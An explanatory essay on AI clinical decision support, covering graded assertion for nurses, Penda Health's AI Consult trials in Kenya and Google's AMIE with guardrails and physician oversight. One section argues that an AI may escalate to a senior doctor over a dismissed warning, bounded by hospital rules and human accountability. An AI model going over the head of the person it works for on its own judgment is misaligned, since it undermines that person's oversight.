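Hospitals teach junior staff to raise a concern in steps, a method called graded assertion. One version, PACE, stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. In an example from RCEMLearning's *Communication PACE*, a nurse sees a patient's oxygen level falling while a doctor is busy with an endoscopy. The nurse first asks whether the doctor is happy with a reading of 85 percent, then states that it is too low, and at 80 percent tells the doctor to stop. In Le Hegarat and Darvill's *Can you PACE yourself?*, the version for a patient with suspected sepsis ends with "You must escalate her care or I will".

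The gentle start avoids provoking the senior person and lets them correct a mistake or misunderstanding without losing face, according to LITFL's *Speaking Up*. The junior can skip it when there is no time. The senior may also have done nothing wrong. In an example from AHRQ's *Tool: Advocacy and Assertion*, a nurse finds a heart patient's pulse and blood pressure raised after the physician has approved the discharge. The nurse needs to report the change without accusing anyone.

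Under the two-challenge rule, which originated in aviation, someone whose concern gets no response must raise it at least twice. If a serious safety concern is still unresolved, they go to a supervisor and, if necessary, further up the chain of command. AHRQ's *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule* advises using the rule only when the risk of harm is high. The challenger must tell the whole team that they have asked for more help, and the person they challenge must acknowledge the concern. Patients and families can also use the rule, though very young children can't.

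### Should an AI follow the same rules?

An AI has no career to protect, so it doesn't need courage to contradict a consultant. It should still begin with a question or a plain report of the evidence, because the consultant may know something that is not in the record.

The second challenge is harder to adapt for an AI. A nurse who contradicts a consultant twice risks a reprimand, which is one reason for the consultant to take the nurse seriously. Software faces no such risk when it repeats a warning, so repetition alone gives the doctor no new information and adds to alert fatigue. An AI's second warning should therefore contain something new, such as a fresh reading or an answer to the doctor's reason for dismissing the first.

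The hardest case is a doctor who has dismissed a serious warning. Should the AI contact someone more senior?

A nurse with the same evidence would have a duty to pursue a warning that a doctor had dismissed, and the patient's need is the same whoever noticed the problem. The doctor may also have dismissed the warning only because they were too busy to read it. Clinicians in the Kenyan clinics did ignore some warnings. If the AI has to stop after a dismissal, a tired doctor's mistake at night may go uncorrected until the next shift.

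Against this, a doctor who examines a patient and rejects a warning is often right, so dismissed warnings contain a larger share of false alarms. Suppose an AI issues 100 serious warnings, of which 30 are correct. The doctors accept 27 of the correct ones and 23 of the false ones, and dismiss the other 50. Sending those 50 to a senior doctor would produce 47 needless calls and three useful ones. If the senior doctor could then prevent the harm, the calls would be worth making as long as

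harm from one missed case > 47/3 ≈ 16 times the cost of one needless call.

That is easily true for a child who may stop breathing, and probably not for an unneeded course of metronidazole. But each needless call would do more harm as alert fatigue set in.

Letting an AI bypass a doctor could also make doctors worse at judging warnings. If any warning they dismiss might be reported to their boss, some would accept bad advice to stay out of trouble. And if the AI goes up the chain needlessly, someone at the hospital has to answer for it, because the AI can't be held accountable as a nurse can.

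These objections rule out a bypass for every dismissed warning, but they are much weaker against one limited to severe harm that could happen soon. If the doctor had not replied, or if new evidence contradicted the doctor's reason, the AI would ask a senior person to look at the patient, without changing any treatment itself. If the doctor had examined the child and given a reason that still fitted the readings, the AI would let the decision stand and keep monitoring. A named manager would be responsible for the rule and check how often these requests changed a patient's care.

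The AI should also tell the first doctor and the nurse at the same time, as the two-challenge rule requires of people. Otherwise two doctors may act on different information. A similar failure happened at a Maryland school, where the principal called in the police over an AI's gun alert without knowing that security staff had cancelled it.

### A message about Maya

At 01:50 the AI warned Dr Reid that Maya was breathing faster and her oxygen level was falling. He replied that she was crying and the sensor kept slipping. Twenty minutes later, the AI has better evidence and sends this:

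> **To:** Dr Okafor, senior doctor on call. **Copied to:** Dr Reid; Nurse Costa, at the bedside. **Sent:** 02:10.
>
> Maya, age 4, bed 12, has pneumonia and her breathing is getting worse. **Please examine her by 02:20.**
>
> Since 22:00 her breathing rate has risen from 34 to 50 a minute and her heart rate from 120 to 152. Her oxygen saturation has fallen from 95% to 90%, although Nurse Costa doubled her oxygen to 2 litres a minute at 01:30. The evening plan was to call you if she needed more oxygen.
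>
> Dr Reid dismissed a warning at 01:50 because Maya was crying and the sensor was slipping. Nurse Costa has since replaced the sensor, and the signal has been clear since 02:00. At 02:05 she recorded that Maya was asleep and grunting with each breath.
>
> It is not known whether a doctor has examined Maya since 01:50, whether her oxygen tube is in place, or what her carbon dioxide level is.
>
> **Please reply by 02:13** to confirm that you are going. If nobody confirms, the system will phone the consultant, Dr Nair, and the nurse in charge. Nurse Costa, if Maya gets worse, call the emergency team immediately without waiting for a reply.

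The AI takes Dr Okafor's name from the contingency plan that the day doctor and Dr Reid agreed on, so it isn't choosing a new person to involve. Her reply should say what she is going to do, because she could press an "accept" button half asleep. Until she takes over Maya's care, Dr Reid remains responsible for it and should go to the bedside too. The times and readings here are examples. If the hospital's rules call for an emergency team at these readings, the AI should tell Nurse Costa to call it straight away, not wait three minutes for an answer.

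## A clinic assistant in Kenya that warns clinicians of likely errors

The red warning that led the Nairobi clinician to drop metronidazole came from AI Consult, a program that Penda Health runs in its 16 clinics in and around the city. Unlike the AI in Maya's case, it alerts only the clinician seeing the patient, not anyone more senior. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe on their own authority after three years of training and a year's internship. In a 2025 trial of AI Consult, 38 percent of the patients were under 18, including 23 percent who were under five.

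### How the three colours work

In the first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, clinicians pressed a button to ask for advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use rose from 4 to 47 percent of visits over eight months. Clinicians often skipped the button when a case looked familiar. They also complained of slow internet and of advice to use drugs or tests they couldn't get. Relying on a button was a weakness because a clinician who is wrongly sure of a diagnosis has no reason to press it.

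Since January 2025, Penda has used a version that runs automatically. The record has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Each time the clinician fills in a field and moves on, the program sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The reply takes about three seconds and contains a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

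| Signal | Meaning | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|
| Green tick | No concerns | Nothing |
| Yellow bell | A moderate concern | Nothing, though they can click to read the advice |
| Red pop-up | A concern critical to safety | Read and acknowledge it before continuing, then either change the plan or leave it |

If the clinician changes the plan, the check runs again and the colour may change too.

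Penda's staff decided what should trigger a red alert by writing instructions and examples for the model. They made missing vital signs a trigger but relaxed the rule on incomplete medical histories, because it interrupted clinicians too often in testing. If the threshold is wrong, Penda is more responsible than OpenAI.

Clinicians can ignore a yellow alert, but heeding one can lead to the discovery of a serious condition. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert pointed to his fast heart rate, so she listened to his chest and heard a whoosh. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri said that without the alert she would have sent him home.

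Treatment errors can remain even when the assistant shows a green tick. In Penda's 2025 study, doctors who reviewed the notes found a treatment error in about a third of the visits where the last check on treatment was green.

Clinicians remain responsible for every diagnosis, prescription and referral, whatever colour the assistant shows, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Patients and parents don't see the AI's screen.

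### What coaching added

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over 39,849 visits. They had 108 doctors rate the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI. From March onwards, clinicians with the AI made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors, 13 percent fewer treatment errors and 32 percent fewer errors in taking the patient's history.

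The reduction in treatment errors works out at one fewer for every 14 visits. We can use this to estimate how often the raters found a treatment error when the clinician had no AI:

(1 ÷ 13.9) ÷ 0.127 ≈ 0.57

The 57 percent error rate partly reflects how strict the raters were. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than they would have by chance. This makes the exact percentages less trustworthy, but the disagreements shouldn't favour either group, because the raters didn't know which clinicians had the AI.

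In February, treatment errors were only 4 percent lower among clinicians with access to the AI, a difference that could easily be chance. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. The program also ran silently for clinicians without access, logging alerts they never saw, so Penda could compare the two groups. The rate began at 35 to 40 percent in both, so clinicians who could see the alerts were resolving hardly any more of the problems than those who couldn't. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) says that many clinicians didn't yet realise how important the red alerts were.

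Penda then began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached people one to one. Managers told each clinician their left-in-red rate and rank among peers, and praised those who did well. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the AI and stayed at about 40 percent among the rest.

Coaching probably wasn't the only reason for the improvement, because Penda's engineers had also made the alerts faster and more reliable. It also didn't work on everyone, since the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse towards the end. The others seem to have learned from the alerts, since the share of visits with a red alert at the first check fell from 45 to 35 percent. But the typical visit took 16.4 minutes with the AI and 13.0 without it, so patients may wait longer to be seen.

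OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it, which is a reason to want independent confirmation.

### Two deaths during the study

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. An infant in the group with the AI died after presenting with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had produced several red alerts advising the clinician to reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. The death came in the first weeks, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen and Penda did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged them. Korom and colleagues could not determine whether the clinician saw the alerts.

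The clinician had a duty to act on an infant's low oxygen with or without an alert. But Penda started using a safety tool before it could tell whether anyone was receiving the tool's warnings. So nobody can say whether the clinician ignored the warnings or never received them, and the answer greatly affects how to assign blame.

The other death was of a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, in the group without the AI. The program had logged several red alerts calling for closer checks of the heart and lungs, but it did not show them to the clinician. This patient received the care that Penda would have given before the tool existed, and the comparison needed a group without alerts. Still, Penda could have asked someone to watch the hidden alerts for immediate dangers. That would have made the comparison slightly less accurate, but the added safety seems worth it.

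The reviewers found no report in which the AI's advice had created a new risk. This is weak evidence that the tool is safe, because there were only 12 reports and all of them depended on staff noticing a problem.

### A trial that measured patients' health

The 2025 study mainly graded notes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a larger test of whether patients did better, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A panel of Kenyan family doctors then decided which patients had a "treatment failure". This covered returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems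 such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment, however, the estimated odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77).

The raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions because the two groups attended different clinics. The researchers randomised clinicians, not patients, and some clinics had far more patients in one group. Zimmerman had 1,088 patients with the AI and 401 without, while Pipeline had 90 with and 585 without. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where most patients were in the AI group, perhaps because sicker people go there, the raw totals make the AI look worse than it is. These invented numbers show how:

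| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 fail (3.0%) | 16 of 400 fail (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 fail (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 fail (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 of 1,400 fail (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 fail (1.9%) |

Failure is a quarter less common with the AI at each clinic, but more common with it when the clinics are combined, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues used a model that adjusts for differences between clinics and between individual clinicians, so the adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, though it depends on the model being about right.

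The estimate is also uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data fit anything from 45 percent lower odds of failure to 8 percent higher. Per 1,000 patients, the estimate is 5 fewer failures, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Michigan Public reported a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. This could mislead a reader, because the decrease appears only after adjustment, and slightly more patients actually had a failure in the AI group than in the comparison group.

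The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2 percent to 1 percent, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths to the AI, but the trial can't show whether the tool is safe in rare emergencies. The results for children did not clearly differ from those for adults, but there were too few failures to rule out a difference.

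### Why better plans may not make patients healthier

In the same trial, the family doctors also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that they approved of the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 70 percent higher when the clinician had the AI.

One explanation for the gap is that most of these patients would have recovered anyway. A child with a cold gets better with or without a needless antibiotic, so leaving it out is good medicine but doesn't change how the child feels two weeks later. Careful prescribing could even look worse on a measure that counts return visits. In the earlier Penda study, patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9 percent, against 12.3 percent of those who received only appropriate ones), presumably because they felt they had been treated.

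The notes may also have improved more than the care did. AI Consult responds to what the clinician types, and sometimes typing more is enough to clear an alert. A fuller note also makes the same plan look better reasoned to a doctor who never met the patient.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined each patient, wrote a plan and revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A physician then examined and treated the same patient and compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory results showed that the feedback led the workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative,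 but also to add needless tests for anaemia and urinary infection.

The Nigerian workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought them closer to the physician's plan, so their judgment did little to filter the advice.

The Nigerian study is a good reason not to treat approval of the notes as proof of better care, and the strongest results for AI Consult depend on that approval. It doesn't show that the same thing happened in Nairobi, because Penda's clinical officers use the tool on patients they are treating, whereas the Nigerian workers knew that their plans would never take effect. The physicians could also be wrong.

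Some of the trial's other measures are less prone to this problem, and most showed no difference. Clinicians with the AI were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly or to diagnose malnutrition in young children. They did prescribe slightly cheaper antibiotics, saving about 15 cents per patient, while the AI cost 4 cents.

### A thousand red alerts

A warning can help clinicians only if they act on it. The expert panel in Agweyu and colleagues' trial reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts, judging the advice and then the clinician's response.

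| What the panel assessed | Result, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The AI's advice | 494 definitely safe and appropriate, 424 mostly so, 40 neutral, 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree |
| The clinician's response | 195 followed it fully, 573 partly, 232 not at all |
| Whether that response was justified | 284 justified, 716 not justified |

When the panel judged a clinician's response unjustified, the clinician seems usually to have done part of what the alert called for. Only 232 responses disregarded the advice completely, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed at least some of it. The 72 percent figure is therefore not the share of cases in which clinicians ignored good advice. A clinician might, for example, check a feverish baby's oxygen as the alert advised but not send the baby to hospital.

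Bad advice can't explain many of the unjustified responses. Even if all 82 alerts rated neutral or worse led to unjustified responses, 634 of the 918 sound alerts (69 percent) would have too.

The panel may have judged too harshly, though, because it worked from records and could not see the patient. A clinician may have known, but not written down, that the family couldn't afford a test or that the child looked much better by the end of the visit. In the earlier study, one Penda clinician complained that the AI gave red alerts for injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything.

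In the earlier study, raters found a diagnostic error in 46 percent of the visits where the clinician left a red alert about the diagnosis unresolved, compared with 20 percent of those that ended on green. So red alerts did pick out riskier visits, but the raters accepted more than half of the diagnoses that clinicians kept despite one. They found treatment errors in 68 percent of the visits with an unresolved red alert about treatment. For tests, the error rate did not clearly differ by alert colour, so a clinician has better grounds for dismissing an alert about tests than one about treatment.

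Clinicians had also disregarded the first version of the tool. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024. In 62 percent of visits, clinicians changed nothing after reading the advice, even though they had asked for it. In 362 visits, they carried on with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance. By the researchers' count, clinicians acted on 22 percent of the beneficial advice and 58 percent of the harmful advice. The second figure may be partly due to cases where the AI endorsed a mistake the clinician had already made, because following that advice required no change of plan.

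### Who answers for an ignored alert?

A red alert makes it harder for a clinician to avoid blame, because someone who has acknowledged a well-founded warning can't easily claim that the harm was unforeseeable. The log also proves that the warning was on the screen. If Njeri had dismissed a red alert about the baby's heart without listening to his chest, she could not easily have defended herself by saying she thought he had a cold.

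A clinician who examines the child and has a good reason to reject an alert has done nothing wrong. But a click on "acknowledge" looks the same whether the clinician thought about the alert for two minutes or didn't read it. Penda could ask for a one-line reason whenever a clinician leaves a serious red alert unresolved. This would protect careful clinicians and show Penda which alerts are often wrong. The requirement should apply only to serious alerts, or clinicians will soon paste in the same reason every time.

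The panel found fault with 72 percent of responses across the whole workforce, so individual carelessness is unlikely to be the main cause. The clinicians were trained and worked in a network with regular audits. They were also busy, and Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour. She finds the advice helpful only about half the time, though it is seldom wrong. An employer who knows that its staff routinely leave serious warnings unresolved has to find out why, as Uber should have after catching 18 drivers on their phones.

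Penda did more than Uber. It measured the problem and coached its staff, and the left-in-red rate halved. But the coaching's success also increases Penda's responsibility, because it can no longer say that nothing would help. The trial added no incentives or enforcement to make clinicians use the advice, which was reasonable because the researchers wanted to test ordinary conditions. Outside a trial, an employer that installed the alerts and then stopped checking how staff responded would share the blame for the harm that followed.

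Pressing clinicians to obey the alerts would be a mistake, however. Ranking them by how few alerts they leave red rewards a clinician who drops a correct prescription to clear the screen as much as one who fixes an error. It would be fairer to have senior clinicians review a sample of responses and count both the sound warnings that staff rejected and the bad advice they followed.

Penda could also use the alerts to decide which patients need another look. It handles over 1,000 visits a day, so if 20 percent end with an unresolved red alert, about 200 patients a day are affected, or a dozen per clinic. That is too many for a senior clinician to re-examine, but many alerts concern gaps in the notes, and only a few will involve a child who might deteriorate overnight. For those few, the rules for speaking up suggest calling someone senior before the child leaves. Penda's call-centre clinicians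 already phone some of its sicker patients the next day, and children with unresolved alerts could be added to their list.

No regulator requires any of this. Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices, decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. Ethics committees and a safety board oversaw the trial, but their role ended with it. Parents can't easily provide this oversight themselves. They learned during the trial's consent process that clinicians might have help from an AI. But a mother who can't see the screen can't know that it showed a red alert about her child, so she can't ask the clinician why the plan stayed the same.

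## An AI that interviews patients while a doctor keeps the decision

At Penda, the clinician talks to the patient and the AI reads the notes. Google has tested the reverse, in which its research system, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), interviews the patient and a doctor reads the notes. Earlier versions of AMIE chatted with actors playing patients and told them what might be wrong. Telling real patients what might be wrong is a job for licensed professionals, so Google built a version that takes the patient's history but leaves the diagnosis and treatment to a doctor. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) call this version guardrailed AMIE in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the work.

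### From the first question to the doctor's approval

Suppose Ana, a 44-year-old patient, types that her stomach has hurt since last night. AMIE first asks general questions about her symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history. It updates a summary before each reply and moves on once it has enough information for a first list of possible causes or reaches a limit on the number of turns. It then asks questions to help tell those causes apart. If the list includes an inflamed gallbladder and a stomach ulcer, it might ask exactly where the pain is and whether she takes ibuprofen. Finally, it sums up what she has said, asks her to correct any mistakes, invites questions and tells her that a doctor will receive the transcript.

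Ana will probably ask what is wrong with her. Google's engineers instructed AMIE not to answer, but a model trained to be helpful may answer a worried patient anyway. A second AI program therefore checks every reply before Ana sees it. If it finds individual medical advice, it rewrites the reply, making at most three attempts so that she isn't kept waiting. Individual medical advice means a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a drug, a test or a change of diet. For example, AMIE can ask Ana about ibuprofen but can't tell her to stop taking it.

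After the chat, a third program writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four parts.

| Part | What it contains | Ana's note |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | What the patient reports | Pain since last night, worse after eating; takes ibuprofen for her back |
| Objective | Measurements, examination findings and test results | Temperature of 38.1°C, taken at home |
| Assessment | Possible diagnoses, with reasons | Inflamed gallbladder; stomach ulcer less likely |
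| Plan | Tests, treatment and follow-up | Examination today, blood tests and an ultrasound scan |

The program writes the parts in this order so that it records the facts before drawing conclusions from them. It then drafts a message telling Ana the likely diagnosis and next steps.

The reviewing doctor works in the clinician cockpit, a screen that Google designed with ten outpatient physicians. It shows the transcript, the note and the message. The doctor can edit the note and the message, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation with Ana. Ana gets no diagnosis until the doctor has chosen. The doctor can do this hours after the chat, when it suits the clinic. Guardrailed AMIE defers every decision to the doctor, unlike CoDoC, the image-reading system described earlier, which defers only the cases it is likely to get wrong.

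### Sixty simulated patients

Vedadi and colleagues hired actors to play 60 scripted cases. Each actor played the same case to AMIE, to a doctor with about five years' experience or less, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. (In the United States, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and treat patients, often under a doctor's supervision.) The clinicians typed their questions, followed the same rule against giving advice as AMIE, and wrote the same kind of note. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who had done the interview. Another 19 doctors graded the results.

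| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message sent to the patient, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

In the first row, AMIE differs from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants by a single interview. Information and advice are also hard to tell apart. One patient had already received a laboratory report of a molar pregnancy, an abnormal pregnancy that can't produce a baby, and asked what the term meant. The nurse practitioner explained it, which seems kinder than refusing. In a clearer breach, a doctor told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that she needed blood tests to adjust her dose, before the reviewing doctor had seen the case. The graders found no interview in which AMIE had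 definitely given advice. But only one grader judged each interview, and when three people labelled older AMIE chats for advice, they agreed only 80 percent of the time.

For each case, the examiners had listed ten "red flags", symptoms that could point to or rule out something serious. AMIE covered 64.2 percent of them, while the two human groups covered 40.0 and 51.7 percent. A good clinician wouldn't ask about all ten, so a good interview can score below 100 percent. Still, in a typical case, nobody had asked about several of the listed symptoms by the time the doctor opened the note.

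The comparison with humans probably favors AMIE. Stutz and Harris (2025) point out in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that Google designed this way of working for an AI and gave the clinicians no training in it. Doctors learn to test a diagnosis as they talk, and many would find keeping it to themselves unnatural. An automated grader also judged whether each diagnosis was correct, though the human graders ranked the three groups in much the same way.

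Reviewing AMIE's work took a doctor about 40 percent less time than a full consultation. But the full consultations were from an earlier Google study in which doctors had to type to their patients. The saving over an ordinary spoken appointment could be much smaller, and nobody has measured it. AMIE's notes also took slightly longer to review than the humans' notes because they were wordier.

### What is the doctor's signature worth?

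The reviewing doctors, who were meant to be the safeguard, improved the diagnosis in 4 of AMIE's 60 cases. Their edits made it worse in 13 and no different in 43. They helped more when a human had done the interview, improving 12 of the early-career doctors' diagnoses and 10 of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

The graders thought the reviewing doctor had made the right decision in only half of AMIE's cases and had not edited the message properly in 43.3 percent.

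Even if review doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate, one reason to require a doctor's signature is that it covers more than the diagnosis. Many edits escalated the patient's care, for example by adding an urgent test or sending the patient to hospital. Others removed invented details. These appeared in AMIE's notes at a rate of 12.5 percent, about as often as the humans misremembered something (14.3 and 21 percent), and Vedadi and colleagues found that the reviewing doctors consistently corrected them. In one case, AMIE left a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Restoring that detail may do more good than reordering a list of diagnoses.

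The grades for diagnosis don't reflect how much each change matters. Counting only the diagnoses, the review would be worth having if

harm prevented by an average improvement > 13/4 ≈ 3.3 times the harm caused by an average worsening.

That could easily be true if the improvements caught dangerous conditions and the worsened cases only lost an unlikely diagnosis from the bottom of the list. But it could also be false, because nobody measured the harm, and the patients were played by actors who didn't have the illnesses.

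AMIE's diagnoses also needed less correction. Its first choice was wrong in about 11 of the 60 cases, compared with about 28 for the early-career doctors, so a reviewer had fewer chances to fix an error and more chances to make a correct diagnosis worse. Some of the 13 worsened cases may be noise, because a diagnosis marked generously the first time will tend to get a lower mark the second time, whatever the doctor changed.

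Vedadi and colleagues also blame the unfamiliar task. The reviewing doctors had general instructions but no proper training. Some of their edits were for billing or for other doctors, and the graders may not have valued these. In interviews, the reviewing doctors complained that the screen gave them too few ways to contact the patient or escalate the case, and they found reviewing tiring. Training and a better screen would probably help. But a busy clinic might also give its doctors little training, and they would have less time than volunteers in a study.

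These replies are good reasons to keep the review, but they don't justify its current form. The reviewing doctors improved AMIE's follow-up recommendations, but when they changed its recommended tests, they generally made them worse. A clinic could ask its doctors to concentrate on how urgent the case is, whether the note matches the transcript and what nobody asked. Doctors who want to change the diagnosis could write down why. Reviewers could also read the transcript and form their own view before seeing AMIE's, though that would use up some of the time saved.

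The doctor's signature also gives the patient someone who must explain the decision. Ana can question a doctor, complain about one and, if necessary, sue. This has some value even if the doctor never improves a diagnosis. But the arrangement suits Google, which designs the interview and the note while the doctor "retains accountability" for the result. It could easily turn the doctor into the "liability sink" that Lawton and colleagues warned about.

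How much blame the doctor deserves should depend on what the review could have revealed. Suppose Ana's gallbladder is inflamed and the doctor sends her a message about indigestion.

If Ana had typed that the pain was on her right side and the note left it out, the doctor could have found it in the transcript. The doctor, the software's maker and a clinic that allowed only two minutes for each review would share the blame. If AMIE had never asked where the pain was, the doctor would have had to notice that the question was missing from the transcript. An experienced doctor might have noticed and asked to see Ana, but it would be harsh to blame one who didn't. If AMIE had listed the gallbladder first and the doctor deleted it, the doctor would be responsible for the change.

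If the AI fails to ask a question, the doctor's only real remedy is to ask to see the patient. The doctors in the study did so in only 4 of AMIE's 60 cases.

### A doctor watching every chat

Google's next study used real patients and much closer supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. *The Lancet* published the peer-reviewed version in October 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). Alphabet paid for this study too.

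One hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment for a new complaint. Clinic staff had decided that none needed emergency care. This version of AMIE lacked the guardrail. At the end of the chat, it told patients what they might have and, if they asked, what the next steps could be. It framed both as topics to raise with their doctor.

A physician watched each chat live on a video call, through the patient's shared screen, with the physician's own camera and microphone off. Seven physicians shared this work. Their training told them to interrupt if any of these happened:

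- There was an immediate concern that the patient would harm themselves or someone else.
- The patient showed significant emotional distress related to the AI.
- The physician saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
- The patient asked to stop.

When the chat ended, the physician debriefed the patient on the same call, to answer concerns and correct anything AMIE got wrong. A different doctor saw the patient at the appointment, after the researchers sent over the transcript and a summary.

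No physician stopped a chat, but in three cases the physician spoke to the patient about something in it. In one case, the physician asked more about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. In another, the physician clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the physician corrected AMIE, which had described an operation the patient had already had as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), published just after the *Lancet* paper, reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats.

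Live supervision did not guarantee that the information reached the next doctor. In 16 of the 60 appointments for which doctors returned surveys, they reported having had no chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand. The researchers had to email the transcripts because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records. A correction made aloud in the debrief would also be missing from the typed transcript, so unless someone passed it on, the doctor could still read that the operation had not happened yet. By hospital standards this was a poor handover, because nobody had to confirm receiving the information and the physician who had watched the whole chat was not the one treating the patient.

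When the doctors did read the material, they found it helpful in 33 of 44 cases and somewhat harmful in one. Researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's records eight weeks later. It matched AMIE's first choice in 56 percent of cases and was somewhere in AMIE's list of up to seven in 90 percent. Physicians who compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the doctors', without being told which was which, rated them about equally good overall but thought the doctors' plans were more practical and better value. This fits the simulated study, where the reviewing doctors helped more with follow-up than with diagnosis. The doctors had an advantage in the comparison because they could examine the patient and read AMIE's list first.

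### How much zero stops in 100 chats can prove

Headlines such as Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* make zero stops sound more conclusive than it is. If 1 percent of all such chats needed stopping, the chance of getting through 100 of them without a stop would be 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. So a study of this size would often record no stops even if thousands of patients a year needed one.

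Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to work out how high the true rate could be. We look for the rate *p* at which 100 chats without a stop would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The Boston result would be surprising if the true rate of stops were above 3 percent, but any lower rate is still a reasonable possibility. For other sample sizes, the rule of three puts the limit at roughly 3 divided by the number of chats. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent appointments during the study. If all of those patients had chatted with AMIE, a 3 percent rate would have meant about 44 stops. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 chats without a stop.

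The count also depends on the physicians' judgment. The physician who stepped in to rule out an emergency might reasonably have called it a potential for clinical harm, the third reason for stopping. That would have made one stop in 100 chats and raised the upper limit to nearly 5 percent. The count doesn't measure harm directly either, because a physician could stop a chat that would have ended well, or miss a mistake that hurt the patient a week later.

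The 3 percent limit applies only to patients like those in the study, who knew that a physician was watching. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this probably discouraged them from testing the AI with, for instance, things they had read online. The study excluded everyone under 18, pregnant patients and people whose main complaint was about their mental health. Participants also needed good enough English and a computer, not just a phone, and tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent patients. The study therefore mostly left out the people least able to notice or contest a mistake. The rule of three gives no limit for children, because none of the chats were with them.

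Keeping such patients out is also difficult. Two people had started chatting with AMIE before it emerged that they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their record. One had a concern related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, and the researchers removed both from the study. A clinic that used AMIE without a physician watching would need another way to notice such cases.

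Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's care.

### Reviewing later or watching live

| | Later review (simulated study) | Live supervision (Boston) |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI tells the patient | No diagnosis or treatment advice | Possible diagnoses and next steps |
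| When a doctor sees the chat | After it ends | As the patient types |
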